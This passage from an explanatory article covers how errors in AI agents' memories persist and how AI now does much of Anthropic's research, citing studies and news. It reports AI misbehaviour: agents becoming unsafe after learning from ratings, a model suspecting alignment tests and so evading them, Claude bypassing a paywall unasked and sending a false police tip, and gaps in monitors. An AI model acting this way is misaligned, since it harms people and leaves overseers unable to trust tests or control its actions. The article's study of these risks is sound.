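| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Memory usually helped, whatever its form. The exception in the table is Llama on science tasks, where storing both attempts and rules gave 7.2%, compared with 9.4% without memory. That is a difference of about one of the 60 test tasks per run. ExpeL, an earlier method that also stores rules drawn from past attempts, did much clearer harm, reducing Llama's success on chores from 29.3% to 7.2%.

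Bad rules may not explain every such failure. On the science tasks, Llama with both kinds of memory made only about 1.2 model calls per task, compared with more than five when it stored only attempts. These tasks take many steps, so the agent apparently stopped almost immediately, and Wang and colleagues did not establish why.

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine settings, counting three older methods that the table leaves out. It averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for storing attempts. It scored below the combination of attempts and rules on Gemma's science tasks, and below Reflexion, an older method, on Gemma's chores (97.3% compared with 98.0%). Both gaps amount to roughly one task. Adding rules to stored attempts improved Gemma's results in two of three tests and worsened Llama's in all three. A stronger model may write better rules or apply them more carefully,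 so the case against storing rules could weaken as models improve.

Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in what it stores, and it also chooses how to use its experience. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran a version that wrote the same kinds of guidance but kept it. On chores, keeping the guidance lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score without any memory, and Qwen's from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse at shopping. This is the study's best evidence that storing rules itself harmed these two models' performance.

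### Do errors regenerate, or do agents only reuse them?

Lower scores could come entirely from agents reusing bad rules that nobody deleted. To check whether bad rules also led to new bad ones, Wang and colleagues traced each new rule's ancestors, the stored rules in the agent's input during the attempts that produced it. They flagged a rule as bad if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they did not. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on chores.

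This pattern would also appear without any inherited error. Rules about difficult tasks tend to come up during difficult tasks, so both the old rule and its successor would look bad even if their advice was sound. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an association. They do not report how many rules were in each group, and they had not checked the totals against the original logs.

They also tested wrong rules directly. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The content of a rule clearly mattered here, perhaps because these were specific procedures, unlike the vague advice that agents ignored in the tests with symbols. But Qwen completed only about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none, and the test ended before any new rules could form.

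There is good evidence that agents reuse stored errors, but only suggestive evidence that they regenerate deleted ones. To test regeneration directly, researchers could plant a false rule in several copies of an agent and delete it after a few rounds. In half of the copies, they would also delete the records of attempts that the rule influenced. They would then count how often the rule returned in each group.

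### Praise without the reason for it

Errors in memory can make an agent unsafe as well as less successful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

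The same researchers wrote 40 short case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained past actions, the ratings they had received, and a new request. None of the seven models they tested acted unsafely without the histories, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases with them. In one example, a medical agent's history showed good ratings for calm reassurance. When a user then reported having been shot, the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

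The record in such a case can be accurate, unlike the one that Eurisko's self-crediting rule falsified. Suppose a customer gets a refund because a kettle arrived broken, and gives the agent five stars. If the entry records only the refund and the stars, without the reason, a later customer who wants a refund after a year because they changed their mind looks like another chance to earn five stars. The rating also measures what pleased the customer, which may differ from what the company can afford or, in medicine, what a patient needs.

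The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often agents build one on their own. In a separate simulation, the record developed over 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behavior stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became unsafe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn praise.

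Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test with 11 newer models. Some of these researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. In customer service, ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases with the histories, and almost never without them. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 0% in all four fields. In sales, by contrast, most models already acted unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without any history, and memory made this worse.

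Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself only partly helped. In the original study, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. With a similar instruction, GPT-5.2 stopped acting unsafely in sales but still did so in every customer service case.

### Harmless entries can add up

Memory can make an agent less safe even if it contains no misleading praise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only and then tested them with harmful requests. On all three safety tests, every model carried out more of the harmful requests than before. In a web browser, for example, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

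A longer input alone can change a model's behavior, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38% of the browser requests with these instructions, close to its original rate, compared with 51% when it used memories that it updated as it worked. The content of the memories therefore caused the increase. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

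The cases suggest that the increase arose partly because a memory of successful tasks shows how to open, place, click and submit, but rarely shows an agent deciding not to act. Some of the increase had a more innocent cause. Agents also learned the correct output format from the memories, which let them complete requests, including harmful ones, that they had previously failed for technical reasons. This was the main cause in 39% of the household cases examined for Claude, and in a smaller share for most other models.

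Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the harm, but the agent then refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks. It had learned from the examples to refuse, but not when refusing was appropriate. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) shows that memory can work better. A simulated household agent tested and verified its lessons about hazards before storing them. After an early setback, it improved steadily on 90 test tasks. At first it would turn off a tap before the cup was full. Later entries in its memory included when to act, so it removed the hazard without abandoning the task.

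What an agent reads can also affect its behavior. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own instruction files during that time. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded less often than before, and for one model the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. This is probably because agents saw many posts about safety or attacks, which made up about a quarter of a random sample from the site.

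### What a supervisor can read, correct and trace

In a text memory, a supervisor can add "because the kettle arrived broken" to a lesson about refunds in a few seconds, which isn't possible in a model's weights. The supervisor can also delete an entry, or switch it off and see whether the agent's behavior changes.

Deleting an entry completely is harder, because an agent may have copied its content elsewhere. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that one fact may exist in logs, summaries, shared memories and stored skills. The solution is to record where each entry came from. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a list of the conversations supporting each fact. If a supervisor deletes one of those conversations, the fact stays as long as another conversation supports it. Otherwise, the software removes the fact and marks the affected summaries for rewriting.

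This works well for facts but could preserve a false rule. "Strike out matching digits" has four supporting attempts, so under the same procedure it would remain until a supervisor had deleted all four.

*MemTX* (2026) extends the idea to actions. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a customer qualifies for a refund, adds this to the customer's profile and pays the refund. When a supervisor withdraws the conclusion, the software sets the profile aside until it can rebuild it from other sources. It also flags the payment, which editing the memory cannot reverse.

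All of this depends on complete records of which entries were derived from which. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a model could still recover a deleted entry's information from an entry derived from it. Deleting everything derived from the original prevented this, but the test software had a record of every connection in advance. Real agents often condense many attempts into one summary without noting which attempt contributed what, and *MemTX* cannot repair connections that were not recorded.

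Even complete records would show only which entries were in the agent's input, not which ones influenced it. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often ignore the content of stored rules, so a bad rule may have had no effect on many of the attempts made with it in the input. A supervisor who deletes all of those attempts also removes good experience. That loss matters because *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents get worse at old tasks when updates push out useful memories.

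Bad entries are easier to deal with before later work builds on them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that tries to disprove each proposed update before storing it. This method reduced how often accepted updates later caused harm and how much they worsened performance on tasks the agent could already do. It also had the best memory performance of the methods compared. In the shopping tests by Wang and colleagues, having a stronger model screen new rules raised the success rate of an agent that stored only rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that look sound on inspection can evidently still hurt performance.

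### Why reading entries one at a time can miss a slow drift

The problem in the harmless-task experiment was that the memory contained hundreds of examples of acting and hardly any of declining. Every entry was acceptable, so a supervisor would have found nothing to delete, whether by reading all of them or by auditing a random sample.

To find this kind of drift, a supervisor has to measure the whole memory, for example by tracking the share of entries that end in a refusal or the share of customers who receive refunds each month. The supervisor can also give the agent the same set of risky requests at regular intervals, with and without its memory, and compare the results. The set has to be large enough, because an agent that now acts unsafely 10% of the time would pass ten out of ten tests about 35% of the time, but fifty out of fifty only about 0.5% of the time.

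Supervisors may also have trouble finding all of an agent's memory. On Moltbook, agents stored what they had learned in six forms, including logs, changes to program code, skill files and the file containing their core instructions, so a supervisor who checked only the folder labeled "memory" would have missed most of them.

If the tests reveal a problem, saved versions of the memory can help locate it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every earlier version for auditing, though the agent normally uses only the current one. With 100 saved versions, a supervisor could test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and find the round where behavior changed in about seven steps. This search would quickly lead to the unreasonable refund in the customer service simulation. If the agent drifts gradually, each version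 is only slightly worse than the last, and there is no single entry to remove. The supervisor has to change the mix of entries, for instance by adding well-explained refusals, and test again to make sure the agent still does its ordinary work.

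## Can people keep supervising as AI does more of the research on AI?

A supervisor who finds that an agent's memory has drifted can restore an earlier version and test it again. Mistakes are harder to undo when agents help build the next AI model. They can enter the new model's training code, data or tests, and that model may then help build its own successor. Recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system designing and developing its successor without people, but companies differ in how they use the term. According to Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some apply it to any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others apply it only to full autonomy.

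### How much of the work AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This figure counts lines of production code, so it doesn't show who decided what to build or which lines mattered. Anthropic's leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

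The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, points out that faster coding can increase the total amount of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spends half their time on coding and half on other work, and every feature needs both. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could finish only twice as many features. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that many of the new lines are for work that engineers would once have skipped.

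Some of that work is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company did not save four years. For this reason, METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value in its survey. People who take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly will report a large speed-up even if the tasks were worth little.

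Staff estimates have other weaknesses. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Timing people is also difficult. In a METR study from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) believes developers have since become faster, but its newer data are weak evidence of how much, partly because it is hard to time someone who runs several agents at once.

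In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

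Claude was both the worker and the grader. People could check whether its grades were biased in its own favor by grading a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing them. The percentage also doesn't show how much depended on the tasks that people still led.

OpenAI said the same month that it had developed an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined work, according to the Associated Press. This claim is harder to compare because it describes what the system can do, not how much of the company's research it does.

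### METR's estimate and what the public can check

The most thorough outside look at any of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held around fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

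The public evidence comes mainly from a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people outside the company see slower progress than people inside it.

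METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Readers cannot check that figure. METR reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the company did not want to speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It also warned that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

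If models improve twice as fast, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both better algorithms and more training compute. Compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

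rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute),

and with the same compute, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. With an algorithmic speed-up of 2.5, that assumption implies 6.25 times as much labor. If labor counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, it would be about 4 times as much.

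### Why review falls behind

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If an engineer has an hour to review a colleague's code and now receives eight times as much of it, they have only seven and a half minutes for the amount they used to review in an hour.

Automatic monitors do some of the checking that people can't. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and that one monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. Another system reads transcripts afterward and flags around 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Suppose 1,000 of each week's flagged transcripts contain a real problem. Even if the software ranked them perfectly, people would see only 5% of those 1,000. If its ranking were no better than chance, they would see an average of one every two weeks.

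Supervisors who read more of the work may still find it hard to tell whether a research decision was good. Anthropic compared Claude models' suggestions with researchers' choices at 129 moments in real research sessions, picked because the researcher had taken a detour and the choice left room for improvement. The models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The November 2025 model won 51% of the comparisons, and the April 2026 model won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20%. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the newer model would win about 42% overall. A supervisor in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so the 64% is no reason to defer to the model.

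Tests become less informative when a model suspects that it is taking one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model can consider this without acting differently. But suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5% of its ordinary tasks and in only 0.5% of the tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of about 0.7%, about one-seventh of the real one.

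Supervisors therefore also need to watch models doing real work, where detection can be slow. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), finding and reporting the case took about two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. In another case, according to Bot Mutiny, Claude bypassed a paywall without being asked to, to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project.

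Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A two-month delay in noticing an error would do more harm when AI systems are doing research on AI. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they make as much progress in two months as they used to make in four, and more of the later work will have built on the error by the time someone notices it.

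### What working with AI does to the reviewer

People who have time to check an AI system's answer may still defer to it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Highly experienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 82% of images when the suggested rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

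A reviewer's judgment can also shift. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the expressions were on average more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers learned this bias and exaggerated it, answering "sad" about 65% of the time.

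New participants then did the same task. On their own, they answered "sad" about half of the time. Next, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched in about a third of cases. They also began to answer "sad" more often themselves, about 56% of the time. People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no comparable shift. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the AI exaggerating the bias and partly to how people regard an AI's answers.

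The effect extended beyond faces. When participants estimated the movement of dots on a screen, they became more biased with a biased algorithm and more accurate with an accurate one. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. They then picked a white man as the likely financial manager in about 38% of choices, up from about 32% before.

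People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people sort images for a made-up medical diagnosis, some with advice from a biased AI. Those who had received the advice went on making the AI's mistakes after it stopped.

None of these experiments involved people reviewing AI research. A code reviewer has more than half a second, can run tests, and may know the subject well. But many reviewers work with the same model all day. If a reviewer picks up a model's habits and then approves data for its successor, the successor will move toward the reviewer's beliefs, which came partly from the earlier model. The reviewer may also lose track of the work. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

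Reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see the model's as a precaution, but participants in the face experiment did this and their judgments still drifted over time. A company would also have to test its reviewers each month on cases with known answers, without AI help, and compare the results.

### Who should approve a change?

Requiring a person to approve every change to a successor model is the most cautious arrangement. A bad change is easiest to stop before other models inherit it. Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. A person also doesn't share the training of the system that proposed the change. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called the move toward full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an interview with the Associated Press.

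There are too many changes for people to review carefully. A reviewer with a few minutes per change will approve nearly all of them, so the approval provides little oversight. Requiring human approval would be more practical if it covered only changes to the parts of the system used to evaluate and constrain the model, such as the reward, the tests, the monitors, the training data and the agents' permissions. Lenat protected a small part of Eurisko's code for the same reason. People would still have to recognize when an ordinary-looking change affects one of these parts, such as a faster data loader that silently drops rare examples.

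Others would have people set goals and audit samples. Anthropic considers the most likely future to be one in which people choose research directions and judge results while AI does most of the rest. One of its experiments supports this division of labor. People chose the problem, which was to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. AI agents designed every experiment. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

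But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents had met the stated goal without fully solving the underlying problem. Random audits can also miss rare faults. If one change in 10,000 is faulty, a careful check of 500 changes has only about a 5% chance of finding a fault, even though a single one might matter.

AI reviewers can read everything, and an automated Claude reviewer now examines each proposed code change at Anthropic before it merges. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, all of which skilled engineers had missed. This is a good argument for using such a reviewer in addition to people, but a weaker one for replacing them, since it would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs, and a model that reviews work by a model from the same family may share that model's blind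 spots. Monitoring systems can also have gaps. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents during a three-week exercise at the company. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live system, but METR has not verified this.

A company could test an AI reviewer by planting known faults and counting how many it catches. The planted faults would have to resemble the mistakes that agents really make, because a reviewer that could tell the two apart would look better than it was.

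Skeptics think these claims overstate what AI can do. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the gains come mostly from tasks that software can mark right or wrong, and do not show that models are getting better at the rest of research. Salvaggio describes a study in which agents received questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but failed badly at the research, and kept going when an approach had clearly stopped working. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years people have used older models to help write newer ones. Liu and colleagues add that a system can keep producing better agents without getting any better at improving them.

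Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on flashes of insight and mostly consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Both sides could be partly right, because METR found that the pace had doubled at a company where AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people. The amount of work people have to review has also grown, whether or not anyone calls the process autonomous.

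Researchers disagree about how long the present division of labor will last. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that a plan is needed even at the lower probability.

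### Thresholds, and what someone would have to see

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if capabilities are advancing, or are expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*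 (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

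To enforce this threshold, a supervisor would need scores for unreleased models, a fixed historical baseline, and records of compute and staffing that help separate AI's contribution from other causes. Even then, the public benchmark data could not show whether the threshold had been reached, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below 2. A policy could require stronger safeguards as soon as the interval includes 2, which would bring them in earlier but cause more false alarms.

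The way AI development is configured could also be a trigger, alongside its speed. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. To apply a rule based on configurations, a supervisor would need to know which steps an AI system controls. For example, an agent that writes training code for a person to test differs from one that also writes the tests and decides whether the new model has passed. The supervisor could learn this from logs of who proposed, checked and approved each change, but not from job titles or the percentage of code written by AI.

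Outsiders can enforce either kind of rule only if they can see the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Limiting access to auditors or officials would address the company's worry about helping competitors, but the public would still have to trust whoever read the documents.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants work to stop until alignment and security are much better. To decide when it could resume, a supervisor would need tests that models do not recognize as tests, or enough evidence from real use to make such tests unnecessary. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. It would also need a way to detect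 secret training runs, which are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Even one company's computing is hard to inspect. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic has published its own figures for one week in July, and points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. An inspector would therefore need to know what each large job was for, as well as how many chips it used.
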